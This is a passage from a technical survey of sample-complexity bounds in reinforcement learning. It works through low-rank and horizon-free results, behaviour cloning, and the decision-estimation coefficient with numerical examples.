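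When the action vectors are known, the learner can replace the uniformly random action with one drawn from an optimal experimental design, the distribution over actions that minimizes the largest prediction variance. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the resulting variance factor is at most the number of entries in each vector. With 10,000 actions and ten entries per vector, the factor is at most 10 instead of 10,000.

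For unknown vectors, Agarwal and Zhang use two random draws. Their algorithm, TS3, keeps a probability distribution over value functions that favours those with small errors on past data and high predicted value. In each episode it draws two functions independently, follows the greedy policy of the first up to a random step, and follows the second from there on. The second function's action takes the place of the uniformly random one. For a finite class that is realizable and Bellman complete, the bound is of order

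H⁴·D₁²·D₂·log²|F| / ε⁴

up to logarithmic factors, where D₁ is the Bellman rank and D₂ the length of the action vectors, each added up over the H steps. With known vectors and experimental design, it improves to H·D₁·D₂·log²|F|/ε². At ε = 0.1 the extra 1/ε² costs a factor of 100, which is small beside the reduction from nine billion lists to 500 numbers.

Without any structure in the actions, features cannot be learned from a reasonable number of samples. Agarwal and Zhang show this by joining N candidate feature maps into a single known map with N·d entries, of which only d matter. Choosing the right candidate then means finding the few relevant entries. They cite a lower bound that rules out finding these entries efficiently when there are about as many actions as entries.

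### Low rank with only a policy class

The polynomial bounds above rely on a class of features, models or value functions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner only a policy class Π, which need not contain an optimal policy. Π can be arbitrary, but the matrix of transition probabilities between states must have rank at most d for every policy in Π. Bounding the spanning capacity instead restricts the policy class and allows any environment.

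Their algorithm plays uniformly at random, but uses only the first 3d steps of each episode. It relies on a regularity in a policy's expected rewards. The state distribution at step h comes from applying the same transition matrix h times, and for a matrix of rank d the Cayley–Hamilton theorem then makes each expected reward a fixed linear combination of the previous d. If d = 2 and the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, for example, the rule is

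R_h = 1.5·R_{h−1} − 0.5·R_{h−2}.

The expected rewards are 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.045 and so on, approaching 0.05. Over 20 steps they add up to 0.92, a total the learner can work out from the first few rewards.

The learner does not know the eigenvalues. It estimates the first 3d expected rewards by importance sampling, fits the coefficients to them, and extrapolates to step H. Importance sampling costs a factor of A^(3d), and extrapolation magnifies the errors. Solving their error bound for the number of trajectories gives

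d⁶·(H/d)^(4d)·A^(3d)·log(d|Π|/δ) / ε².

Dann and colleagues omit d⁶ and, in their introduction, round the rest up to (HA/d)^(4d)·log(d|Π|)/ε². They allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, which includes the case where the total reward is at most 1.

The stated lower bound for two actions is of order (H/d)^(d/2)/ε², so a learner with only a policy class cannot avoid exponential dependence on the rank d. At d = 40 and H = 400, this bound is 10²⁰/ε². With the same rank, horizon and number of actions, OLIVE's bound is about 2·10¹¹/ε² times the log of the class size. The lower bound does not apply to OLIVE because its class contains the optimal value function.

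The exponents of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of eight, and the lower bound does not show how the sample complexity grows with A. The upper bound is useful only for long episodes. With two actions, its leading factor drops below random play's 2^H at 49 steps for d = 2, and at 232 steps for d = 10. The bound also requires the transition rule and the policy to stay the same throughout the episode. If the state includes the step number, the rank is generally at least H − 1, so random play over the whole episode is better.

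### Computationally efficient learning in 2026

REP-UCB and RAFFLE must find an optimal policy in the fitted model in every round. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this planning step with a simpler one. Its optimistic actor-critic algorithm, Opt-AC, works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of every action, including a bonus, under the rules already chosen for later steps, and picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates need only ordinary regression on data simulated from the fitted model.

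The computational gain is hard to quantify. Huang and colleagues calculate that planning by regression requires an accuracy exponential in H, but this is an upper bound for one method. Uehara and colleagues had already described planning in a fitted low-rank model as solvable in polynomial time by linear regression on the fitted features.

Opt-AC needs on the order of

H⁵·d³·A²·log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε²

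trajectories when each step can pay up to 1. Measuring ε as a fraction of the range of values turns H⁵ into H³, a conversion that is exact if no step pays more than 1/H of the total. The theorem assumes a known reward function, a fixed first state and a realizable class in which every candidate is a valid probability model. The learner also needs a distribution over states and actions that covers, in every fitted model, the states an optimal policy would visit there. Poor coverage makes the regressions more demanding but doesn't increase the number of trajectories.

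In the setting of the table, Opt-AC's bound is 80 billion for ten actions, which is 100 times OLIVE's, and 8·10¹⁶ for 10,000 actions, which is 100,000 times OLIVE's. Avoiding a search through the class therefore multiplies the bound by d·A.

Huang and colleagues report that Opt-AC improves on RAFFLE by a factor of d, but they compare it with a rounded-up version of RAFFLE's bound, d⁴·A² instead of d²·A·(d² + A). Ignoring logarithms, Opt-AC's bound for d = 10 is smaller than the exact RAFFLE bound only up to 11 actions. If the squared logarithm in RAFFLE's bound is really necessary, Opt-AC's bound is smaller whenever the log class size exceeds d.

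Huang and colleagues also show that many environments with smooth random transitions are approximately low-rank, with an error of ζ at a rank d of order 1/ζ². An error of 0.01 corresponds to a rank of order 10,000, which makes d³ alone of order 10¹². Their theorem does not yet cover environments that are only approximately low-rank.

Their experiments compare a practical variant with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on simulated control tasks with four runs each. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average score rose from 4,994 to 6,152 with the new features and to 6,454 when the bonus was added. On Ant, a four-legged walker, the features raised the score from 2,081 to 2,701, but adding the bonus lowered it to 1,910. The runs varied by several hundred points, so the evidence for the bonus is weak.

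Sample complexity rises further when the learner must also satisfy a constraint, such as a minimum expected level of safety. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*. The regret of their algorithm grows as A^(3/2)·K^(3/4) over K rounds, so bringing the average regret below ε takes on the order of A⁶/ε⁴ rounds, each with 2H + 1 trajectories. With known features the regret grows only as K^(1/2), and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a learner with unknown features can achieve the same rate.

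## Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

OLIVE's bound contains a factor of H³, GOLF's a factor of H² and FLAMBE's a factor of H²². It isn't obvious that any of them is necessary when total reward is at most 1. Jiang and colleagues proved a lower bound of order M·A·H/ε² for small environments, but those environments have M separate states at each step, so the total number of states also grows with H. A fairer test lengthens the episodes without changing the environment.

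For this test, let S be the number of states, counting a state only once even if it can occur at several steps, and suppose that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every step. A policy may still act differently at different steps. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, asked whether anyone could prove a lower bound that grows with H in this setting.

The best upper bounds at the time had a leading term of SA/ε², which matches the lower bound and does not depend on H. But they assumed that the reward at each step is at most 1/H. Without that assumption, all the reward can come from a single step, as in a game that is won or lost at the end, and their leading term becomes SAH²/ε².

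By a rough calculation, the number of episodes needed should still grow with H. If each estimated transition probability is off by η, the errors can add up to H·η over an episode, so the learner needs η to be of order ε/H. Estimating a probability this accurately takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. The learner gets at most H samples per episode, so it needs at least on the order of H/ε² episodes. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured this linear dependence on H.

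### A small set of policies and synthetic trajectories

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* Their algorithm searches over policies, so it needs a finite policy class and a way to test every policy in the class on the same data.

The class of all deterministic policies is too large. With S states, A actions and horizon H, it contains A^(SH) policies, and the logarithm of this number grows linearly with H. Wang, Du and colleagues instead round all probabilities and rewards to multiples of a small η and keep one optimal policy for each rounded environment. There are at most (1/η + 1)^(S²A + SA) rounded environments, and for any true environment, at least one of the kept policies has a value within 8HSη of optimal. Setting η = ε/(32HS) makes this loss at most ε/4.

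For ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the log of the number of policies falls from 6,931 to about 3,300 at 1,000 steps, and from 6.9 million to about 4,800 at a million steps. The policies still depend on the step number, but the learner can derive each one from a short description of an environment that doesn't change over time.

To test the policies, the learner reuses individual transitions:

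1. For every state-action pair, keep a queue of the rewards and next states observed there, in order.
2. To simulate a policy, start in the first state and look up the policy's action. Take the next unused sample from that pair's queue, move to the state it gives, and continue for H steps.
3. If a queue runs out, record a failure.
4. Do this in many independent sets of queues. If a policy fails in more than a fraction 3ε/16 of them, run it in the real environment and add the new samples. Otherwise count its failures as zero reward.
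5. Return the policy with the highest average reward.

A simulated trajectory that doesn't fail needs no new episodes, and because each sample appears in it at most once, the simulation follows the policy's true distribution. The number of episodes therefore depends on how many policies the learner has to run in the environment. If a policy's simulations often fail, the policy must visit some state-action pair much more often than the policies already run. A pair can be visited at most H times in an episode, so this can happen only about log H times per pair. The learner therefore has to run at most about S·A·log H policies. The proof requires independent samples, so each time the learner runs a new policy, it also collects new data for all earlier ones, which squares the number of runs.

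The number of sets of queues is of order log|Π|/ε², from the usual union bound. Altogether, the learner needs on the order of

S⁵·A⁴·log³H / ε³

trajectories, leaving out δ and logarithms of the other quantities. For ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is below S·A·H²/ε² only for episodes of more than about 30,000 steps. The algorithm also has to simulate every policy in the class, and their number is exponential in S and A. Wang, Du and colleagues conjectured that S·A/ε² trajectories are enough, up to powers of log H and other logarithmic factors.

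### Removing the logarithm

The conjecture soon turned out to be nearly right. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites an efficient algorithm, monotonic value propagation (MVP), that needs S·A/ε² + S²·A/ε trajectories, up to logarithmic factors that include H. MVP plans optimistically in an estimated model, and its analysis bounds the variance of the total reward instead of adding up worst-case errors.

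Li, Wang and Yang's own result removes H from the bound altogether. Their learner needs

(S·A)^(O(S))·log(1/δ) / ε⁵

trajectories, where O(S) stands for a constant times S. The proof relies on stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step. There are only A^S of them, whatever the horizon.

However, stationary policies cannot always replace non-stationary ones. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/(2H) and leaves the learner in the same state, while another gives 1/2 and ends all further rewards. The best policy takes the first action until the last step and then switches, for a total reward of almost 1. A deterministic stationary policy gets only 1/2. Li, Wang and Yang therefore use stationary policies to approximate how often other policies visit each state, and use the resulting estimates to evaluate every policy, stationary or not. With a generative model, they reduce the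 bound to S⁶·A⁴·log(1/δ)/ε³ batches of H calls each.

*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) removed the exponential dependence on S. In the usual analysis, the n-th visit to a state-action pair contributes about 1/n to the error, and these terms add up to about the logarithm of the number of visits. A single episode can include up to H visits, so log H appears in the bound. The paper's learner first uses some episodes only to collect data. After that, the number of visits can grow only by a factor that doesn't depend on H, so the logarithm of this factor doesn't depend on H either.

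*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reached the optimal leading term in the regret. This was difficult because the optimal values change with the time remaining, even though the environment doesn't. An estimated transition probability therefore has to be accurate for H different value functions, and a union bound over them introduces a factor of log H.

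The solution relies on the fact that, with non-negative rewards, a state's value never rises as the remaining time shrinks. If the learner rounds all values down to multiples of 0.01, the rounded values of ten states can fall at most 1,000 times in total. There are then at most 1,001 different rounded value functions, even if the episode has a billion steps. Simple rounding can add variance, so Zhou and colleagues round only the values far from the average and bound the rest separately.

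They also prove that adding one step to a long episode raises the optimal value very little. With ten states, going from 1,009 to 1,010 steps raises it by at most 1%. The learner can therefore reserve the end of each episode for exploration and lose little value.

The table lists the bounds without δ or any logarithms except those of H. The last column is for ten states, two actions, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1.

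| Result | Trajectories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Du and colleagues | S⁵A⁴·log³H/ε³ | 5·10¹¹ |
| MVP | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε)·log H | 28,000 |
| Li, Wang and Yang | (SA)^(O(S))/ε⁵ | 10¹⁸ if the exponent is S |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | S⁹A³/ε² | 8·10¹¹ |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 8·10⁹ |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | 2,000 |

Removing log H currently matters only in theory. In this example, MVP's bound would exceed that of Zhou and colleagues only if log H were above about two million. Their leading term exceeds S⁸A³/ε only when ε is below about 2.5·10⁻⁸. They leave open whether the S⁸A³ term can be removed. If it can, learning in a small environment with fixed dynamics is no harder than a contextual bandit problem with the same S and A, up to logarithmic factors.

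### Large model classes

The queues and visit counts above work only if the learner sees the same states repeatedly. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner with a large model class can also avoid powers of H. The class P is a finite set of candidate transition models, one of them correct. The reward function is known, the first state is fixed, and the transition probabilities do not change from step to step.

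The algorithm itself is standard. Before each of K episodes, the learner computes how likely each candidate makes all the transitions recorded so far. It keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within

β = 4·log(K|P|/δ)

of the highest. These candidates form the version space. Among them, the learner picks the model and policy with the highest predicted value, runs that policy and adds its H transitions to the data. For a million models, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, β is about 104 for any horizon.

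This rule limits how wrong a surviving model can be on past data. Measure its error on one transition by the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted distribution p and the true distribution q of the next state,

D² = ½·Σ(√p − √q)².

On each transition, the square root of the likelihood ratio between a false model and the true one is multiplied by 1 − D² on average. A model whose errors total much more than log(K|P|/δ) has therefore almost certainly been eliminated from the version space. With the threshold β, the errors of every surviving model total at most 3·log(K|P|/δ), or about 78 in the example. This limit covers all steps of all past episodes, and it doesn't rise when longer episodes supply more transitions.

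The learner also needs a model with small errors on past data to have small errors in the next episode. The eluder dimension d measures how often this can fail. It works like the Bellman-eluder dimension, but uses single state-action pairs instead of roll-in policies to detect false models.

The learner cannot update its model in the middle of an episode, so a bad model may make many errors before the next update. Wang, Zhou and colleagues set aside the episodes where this happens. There are at most about d·log(K|P|/δ) of them, and the learner loses at most 1 in each. Over all other episodes, the errors add up to about d·log(K|P|/δ), up to a factor of log(KH).

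### How the variance removes the horizon

Small errors in the predicted transitions still have to translate into a small error in the predicted value. The usual argument bounds the error at each step by the full range of values times the distance between the two distributions, and then adds up H steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues replace it with an inequality that takes the variance into account. For two distributions f and g on the interval from 0 to 1,

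|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ 4·√(Var(f)·T) + 5T

where T = Σ(f − g)²/(f + g) is the triangular discrimination, which is at most four times D². If f has little variance, the two means must be close.

In the application, f and g are the true and predicted distributions of the next state's value. The variance of this value at each step, summed over an episode, equals on average the variance of the total reward. The total reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, however long the episode is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error over the episode is then at most 4·√(¼·ΣT) + 5·ΣT, where ΣT is the sum of T over all steps.

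Suppose ΣT is 0.01 and the errors are spread evenly over the steps. With 100 steps, the usual argument gives a total value error of about 1, which is uninformative. With 10,000 steps, it gives about 10. The variance argument gives 0.25 in both cases.

The actual proof has to deal with the fact that the learner uses the value function of its fitted model, whose variances need not add up to 1/4. Wang, Zhou and colleagues bound the difference between the fitted and true value functions through a series of higher and higher moments, at the cost of logarithmic factors. The resulting bound on the regret over K episodes is of order

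√(ΣVar·d·log|P|) + d·log|P|

up to logarithms of K, H and 1/δ, where ΣVar adds up the variances of the total reward under the K policies played.

A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity. If the learner stops after K episodes and returns one of its K policies at random, the expected loss is the regret divided by K. At least two thirds of the policies lose at most three times this average, so drawing a few policies and testing them finds a good one with high probability. Because each variance is at most 1/4, the number of trajectories is of order

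d·log|P| / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. GOLF's bound has an additional H², which is a factor of a million at 1,000 steps. If all transitions are deterministic, the variances are zero, and the bound improves to d·log|P|/ε without the learner having to know this in advance.

Even log H disappears if the learner, instead of exploring, uses recorded trajectories that cover a good policy well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues prove that on the order of C·log(|P|/δ)/ε² trajectories are then enough to match that policy, where C compares a model's errors along the good policy with its errors on the recorded data.

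The dimension d can be much larger than the Bellman rank or witness rank. In the FLAMBE paper's example with M possible first states, the rank is 2, but each state can expose a new false model, so d is at least about M. Since the log class size is also proportional to M, the bound grows with M², while OLIVE's grows only with M. In the tree version of the combination lock, d is about A^H, so the bound still depends exponentially on the horizon through d.

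### Dynamics that change from step to step

All of these results assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step. If each step has its own transition model, chosen independently from a class P₁, then the full class has |P₁|^H members and

log|P| = H·log|P₁|.

The theorem of Wang, Zhou and colleagues applies unchanged if the state includes the step number, but log|P| then grows with H. The factor d can also grow with H, because the learner may need separate evidence about each step. In that case the bound d·log|P|/ε² grows with H², even though H does not appear in the formula.

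The same applies to neural networks. A single network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits that takes the step number as an input has a log class size of at most 11,090. Using a separate network for each of 100 steps raises this bound to 1.1 million. An intermediate case is an environment whose rules change only once, at an unknown time. Two models and a switching time describe it, so the log class size is 2·log|P₁| + log H.

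In small environments, letting the dynamics change from step to step increases the sample complexity by exactly one factor of H, up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound with an example, given here for total reward at most 1. A machine yields reward 1/H at every step until it breaks down, which happens with probability about 1/H per step. At each step, one of A actions lowers this probability by about ε/H. A learner that never finds these actions loses total reward on the order of ε.

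To find the best action for one step, the learner has to distinguish breakdown rates of about 1/H that differ by ε/H. A breakdown indicator with mean 1/H has a variance of about 1/H, so this takes about

(1/H) / (ε/H)² = H/ε²

trials per action. If the best action differs from step to step, an episode contains at most one trial for each step, and the learner needs about A·H/ε² episodes. If the best action is always the same, an episode contains up to H trials of it, and A/ε² episodes are enough. With S/2 independent machines, one of which the learner meets in each episode, the bound becomes S·A·H/ε².

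A single machine has A^H possible sequences of best actions, so the log class size is H·log A. The factor H in the lower bound is therefore the log class size, up to a factor of log A.

Many papers state the tabular rate as S·A·H³/ε² rather than S·A·H/ε² because they allow a reward of up to 1 at each step. Values then range up to H, so an error of ε is only a fraction ε/H of the range. Replacing ε by ε/H in S·A·H/ε² gives S·A·H³/ε². Two of the three factors of H therefore come from the scale of the rewards, and the third comes from the changing dynamics.

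Chen and colleagues show that a version of MVP attains this rate for every accuracy, without the large additional terms in earlier bounds. The algorithm updates its estimate for a state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two. This leaves few possible update schedules, so the proof can take a union bound over all of them. For ten states, two actions, 20 steps and an error of a tenth of the range, the rate gives 40,000 trajectories, compared with 2,000 for fixed dynamics. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved an equally complete result for fixed dynamics.

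### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning removes exploration from the problem. The learner receives n expert trajectories and tries to match the expert's value without seeing any rewards. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Theorists long thought that this method scales poorly with the horizon, because one early mistake can lead the learner into states that the expert never visited.

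The earlier analysis bounds the average error rate per step by about log|Π|/n. The policy can make a mistake at any of the H steps in an episode, and each mistake can forfeit the whole reward, so the loss could be as large as H·log|Π|/n. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, remove the factor H by counting trajectories instead of steps.

Let ρ be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, so the loss is at most ρ. The value of ρ is the same whether it is measured on the expert's episodes or the learned policy's, because both policies visit the same states with the same probabilities until the first disagreement, and what happens afterwards doesn't change whether a disagreement has occurred.

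For a class of deterministic policies that contains the expert's, a short calculation then gives the sample complexity. A policy that disagrees with the expert in more than a fraction ε of episodes matches all n recorded trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the union bound,

n = log(|Π|/δ) / ε

trajectories rule out all such policies. For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 169 trajectories, for any horizon and any number of actions. Random play needs 14.7 billion for the same class with only 20 steps and two actions.

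Foster, Block and Misra extend the argument to classes that include randomised policies. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, so it picks the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most likely. Developers train language models on text with the same loss. For a deterministic expert, the learner needs at most 8·log(2|Π|/δ)/ε trajectories, or 1,401 in the example.

If the expert's policy is stochastic, matching its value takes on the order of log|Π|/ε² trajectories in the worst case. As with model classes, this bound does not depend on H because the relevant variances add up to at most the variance of the total reward.

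As with models, the bound can still depend on the horizon through the class size. With S states, the log class size is S·log A for stationary policies and H·S·log A for policies with a separate rule at each step. With separate rules, asking the expert for advice during the learner's own episodes can help if the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward. When all steps share the same parameters, Foster, Block and Misra prove that such advice cannot, in general, improve on the bound for recorded trajectories. Their lower bound holds even with two policies, two states and two actions.

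Experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game also tested the prediction, varying episode length while keeping the total reward on the same scale. For a given number of expert trajectories, the cloned policy's loss stayed about the same for the robot as episodes became longer, and fell slightly for the game. Text length also made little difference in simplified experiments with language models, although the results were less clear.

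## The decision-estimation coefficient and the missing log of the class size

Learning is fast when Bellman rank, witness rank, coverability or the eluder dimension is small, but none of them has to be small for learning to be fast. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, by Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin, introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which gives both an upper and a lower bound on how hard it is to learn in any realizable model class. The coefficient is small in all the cases that Bellman rank and bilinear classes cover. The two bounds differ mainly by a factor of log|M|, where |M| is the class size.

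### Reward lost and information gained

V_M(π) denotes the value of policy π in model M, π_M the best policy in that model, and M(π) the distribution of the trajectory that π produces there. The coefficient uses the squared Hellinger distance D² between such distributions, defined as in the previous section but without the factor ½, so D² ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no outcome. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, D² is about 0.01. Telling two distributions apart takes on the order of 1/D² samples, which is about 100 flips for these coins.

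Suppose the learner's current guess at the environment is a reference model M̂, and it draws its next policy from a distribution p. The coefficient is

dec_γ(M̂) = min max E[ V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̂(π)) ]

where the minimum is over p, the maximum is over the models M in the class, and the expectation is over π drawn from p. The difference in values is the reward the learner loses if M is the true model. The distance measures how far the trajectories would depart from what M̂ predicts, and so how much the learner would find out. The number γ sets the price of information in units of reward and has nothing to do with discounting. If the coefficient is small, some way of choosing policies either loses little reward or reveals that the guess was wrong, whichever model is true.

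The distance covers the whole trajectory because any part of it may be informative. In one of the paper's examples, a bandit's best action gives a reward whose low-order digits encode that action's number, so the learner only has to try each action about once. A measure based on average rewards would not capture the information in those digits.

Observations unrelated to the task do not change the coefficient. For the robot whose camera also shows passing traffic, adding traffic rules to the model class steeply increases the log of the class size but leaves the coefficient the same.

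### Estimation-to-Decisions

The algorithm that goes with the coefficient is Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D. Each episode has three steps:

1. Compute an estimate M̂ of the environment from all trajectories so far.
2. Find the distribution p that attains the minimum in dec_γ(M̂).
3. Draw a policy from p, run it for one episode and record the trajectory.

The analysis takes only a few lines. The true model M⋆ is one of the models in the maximum, so the expected loss in an episode is at most dec_γ(M̂) plus γ times the squared distance between M⋆ and M̂ under the chosen policy. Over T episodes,

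regret ≤ T·max dec_γ(M̂) + γ·(total estimation error).

E2D can estimate the true model by averaging all the candidate models, weighting each by the probability it assigns to the data so far. Every model starts with weight 1/|M|, so the average assigns the full data at least 1/|M| times the probability that the true model does. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds the true model's by at most log|M|. In expectation, this excess is at least the total squared Hellinger distance between the estimates and the true model. So the estimation errors add up to at most log|M| on average, however many episodes the learner plays, which is how the log class size enters the bound. For a million models, this limit is 13.8.

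For many problems the coefficient is at most C/γ for some number C. Choosing γ = √(CT/log|M|) makes the average loss at most 2·√(C·log|M|/T), so

T = 4C·log|M| / ε²

episodes bring it down to ε. The algorithm saves samples rather than computation, since step 2 requires solving a minimax problem over the whole class in every episode.

### The coefficient of a bandit, by hand

Take a bandit with A actions, no contexts and rewards between 0 and 1. Let m_a be the true mean reward of action a and m̂_a its estimate, and let g_a be the gap between m̂_a and the highest estimate. A good choice of p is inverse gap weighting,

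p_a = 1 / (λ + 2γ·g_a)

where λ is the number between 1 and A that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one of ten actions has an estimated mean of 0.6 and the other nine have 0.5. For γ = 100, the learner plays the apparent best action 59% of the time and each of the others 4.6% of the time. For γ = 1,000, the figures are 95.5% and 0.5%.

The expected loss under p is the sum of three parts:

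- **The gap in the estimates, Σ p_a·g_a.** Each term is at most 1/(2γ), and the term for the apparent best action is zero, so the sum is at most (A − 1)/(2γ).
- **The average overestimate, Σ p_a·(m̂_a − m_a).** Since x ≤ γx²/2 + 1/(2γ) for any x, this is at most γ/2 times the mean squared error of the estimates, plus 1/(2γ).
- **The amount by which the best true mean exceeds the highest estimate.** If b is the truly best action, this equals (m_b − m̂_b) − g_b. The same inequality, with γ·p_b in place of γ, bounds it by γ/2 times the mean squared error, plus 1/(2γ·p_b) − g_b. By the choice of p, these last two terms equal λ/(2γ), which is at most A/(2γ).

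The loss is at most A/γ plus γ times the mean squared error. The squared difference between two means is at most the squared Hellinger distance, so the coefficient is at most A/γ.

For a lower bound, let each of the A actions in the reference model give a reward with probability 1/2, and let model i raise that probability to 1/2 + Δ for action i. Averaged over the A models, any distribution p has regret at least Δ/2. It also puts probability 1/A on the special action on average, so the average squared distance is at most 3Δ²/A. The coefficient is therefore at least Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/A. Setting Δ = A/(12γ) gives A/(48γ), provided γ is at least A/3.

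So C is of order A. If the learner could see the rewards of all the actions in every round, the coefficient would be of order 1/γ, without the factor A.

### The same coefficient at two radii

The original lower bound had several weaknesses besides the missing logarithm. It used only models close to the reference, for example, and the reference had to belong to the class, although an average of models usually doesn't. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed these by replacing the price γ with a hard limit. For a learner that only has to return a good policy at the end, their constrained coefficient is

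dec(ρ) = min max { E_p[ V_M(π_M) − V_M(π) ] : E_q[ D²(M(π), M̂(π)) ] ≤ ρ² }.

The learner explores with policies drawn from q and returns a policy drawn from p, and the minimum is over both distributions. The maximum is over the models that exploration with q would hardly distinguish from the reference model M̂. dec(ρ) is the resulting value for the worst M̂ among all averages of models in the class.

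Under uniform exploration in the bandit, model i's average squared distance from the fair coins is about Δ²/A. An advantage of up to Δ = ρ√A therefore stays within the limit ρ² and can go unnoticed. With ten actions and ρ² = 1/1,000, this is an advantage of up to 0.1.

After T episodes, any algorithm has an expected loss of at least order

dec(√(1/T))

in some model of the class, as long as the coefficient is not too small relative to the radius. A new version of E2D achieves a loss of at most order

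dec(√(log|M|/T)).

Both statements leave out logarithms of T and 1/δ. If dec(ρ) = ρ√C, the number of episodes needed is at least of order C/ε² and at most of order C·log|M|/ε².

Only the total estimation error is bounded, so the estimate in any particular episode, including the last, may be poor. But in at least half of the exploration episodes, the true model lies within the radius of the estimate, which makes the distribution p for that episode good. The new algorithm picks a few exploration episodes at random, replays each one's exploration policies many times to get a fresh estimate, and compares this with the old one. It returns a policy from the episode where the two estimates agree best.

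### Exploration without estimation

The proof of the lower bound takes an algorithm and considers the policies it would play and return if the reference model were true. It then finds two models in the class that are nearly indistinguishable from the reference under those policies, but where policies good in one are mostly poor in the other. A radius of about √(1/T) is the largest for which the data from T episodes look nearly the same under all three models. The algorithm therefore returns almost the same policies in both models and does badly in at least one.

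The two models depend on the algorithm, so the proof can always use an action that the algorithm rarely tries. This is how the factor A enters the bound for bandits. But the argument only concerns the evidence that distinguishes a few models. It accounts for exploration, meaning how long it takes to find any evidence of the difference, but not for estimation, meaning how long it takes to identify the right model when every episode contains a little evidence about all of them.

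Linear bandits show the difference. An action is a vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and the reward is its inner product with an unknown vector θ, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. (Coin-flip rewards with means between 1/4 and 3/4 would stay between 0 and 1 and change only constants.) Suppose θ has length ε. If the learner tries the d coordinate directions equally often, the squared expected reward averages ε²/d, so the learner can detect that θ is not zero in on the order of d/ε² rounds, which is the rate the coefficient gives.

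To earn a reward close to ε, though, the learner must know the direction of θ. After T rounds it has tried each coordinate T/d times and can estimate that coordinate of θ to within about √(d/T). The squared errors over all d coordinates add up to d²/T, which falls to ε² only when T is of order d²/ε². Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that no algorithm can do better. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, detection takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and learning the direction takes on the order of a million. The log of the class size, after covering, is of order d, so here the upper bound is right and the lower bound is too small.

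For the combination lock, by contrast, the lower bound is the tight one. The learner can try every action sequence once, which takes A^H episodes, and the coefficient gives a lower bound of the same order. The upper bound is larger by an unnecessary factor of the logarithm of the class size, which is 13.9 for 20 steps and two actions. In the table, the first and last columns of figures give the rates up to logarithmic factors, and the middle column gives the logarithm of the number of models or, for the contextual bandit, of policies.

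| Problem | Lower bound from the coefficient | Estimation term | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A actions | A/ε² | log A | A/ε² |
| Combination lock without noise | A^H | H·log A | A^H |
| Linear bandit | d/ε² | d | d²/ε² |
| Contextual bandit with C contexts | A/ε² | C·log A | A·C/ε² |

In the contextual bandit, the learner can use inverse gap weighting separately in each context, so the coefficient stays at A/γ for any number of contexts. The lower bound it gives therefore does not include the factor C.

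Reinforcement learning has examples of both kinds. For small environments whose dynamics change from step to step, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* derives a lower bound of order S·A·H/ε², which is the correct rate. For low-rank environments with d known features, its lower bound is d/ε², but the correct rate grows with d². A correct formula must therefore include log|M| for some classes and omit it for others.

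### The interactive Fano method

Statisticians have long had a tool for proving that a logarithm is necessary. Suppose someone draws the true model at random from m candidates, and no decision is good for two of them. Without data, the learner makes a good decision with probability at most 1/m. If the data contain I units of information about the choice of model (the mutual information, in natural logarithms), Fano's method shows that the learner fails with probability at least

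1 − (I + log 2)/log m.

With a million candidates and at most 0.1 units per sample, the learner needs at least 62 samples to succeed half the time.

Lower bounds are harder to prove in reinforcement learning because one policy may be good for many models and because the amount of information depends on which policies the learner runs. Chen and colleagues handle both problems by comparing the real data with "ghost data" from a fixed reference distribution, which contain no information about the true model. They calculate the chance that a learner who sees only ghost data finds a good policy. If this chance is tiny and the real data differ little from the ghost data, the learner probably fails on the real data too. The older Fano bound and the lower bound of Foster and colleagues are both special cases. In the latter, the ghost data come from the reference model M̂.

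The new method leads to a measure of how hard it is to guess a good policy. The fractional covering number is

N(ε) = min max 1 / p( π is within ε of the best policy in M )

where the minimum is over distributions p on policies and the maximum is over models M. It is the expected number of blind guesses until the first good one, in the worst model. For a bandit with A actions it is at most A, for the lock it is A^H, and for a linear bandit it is exponential in d.

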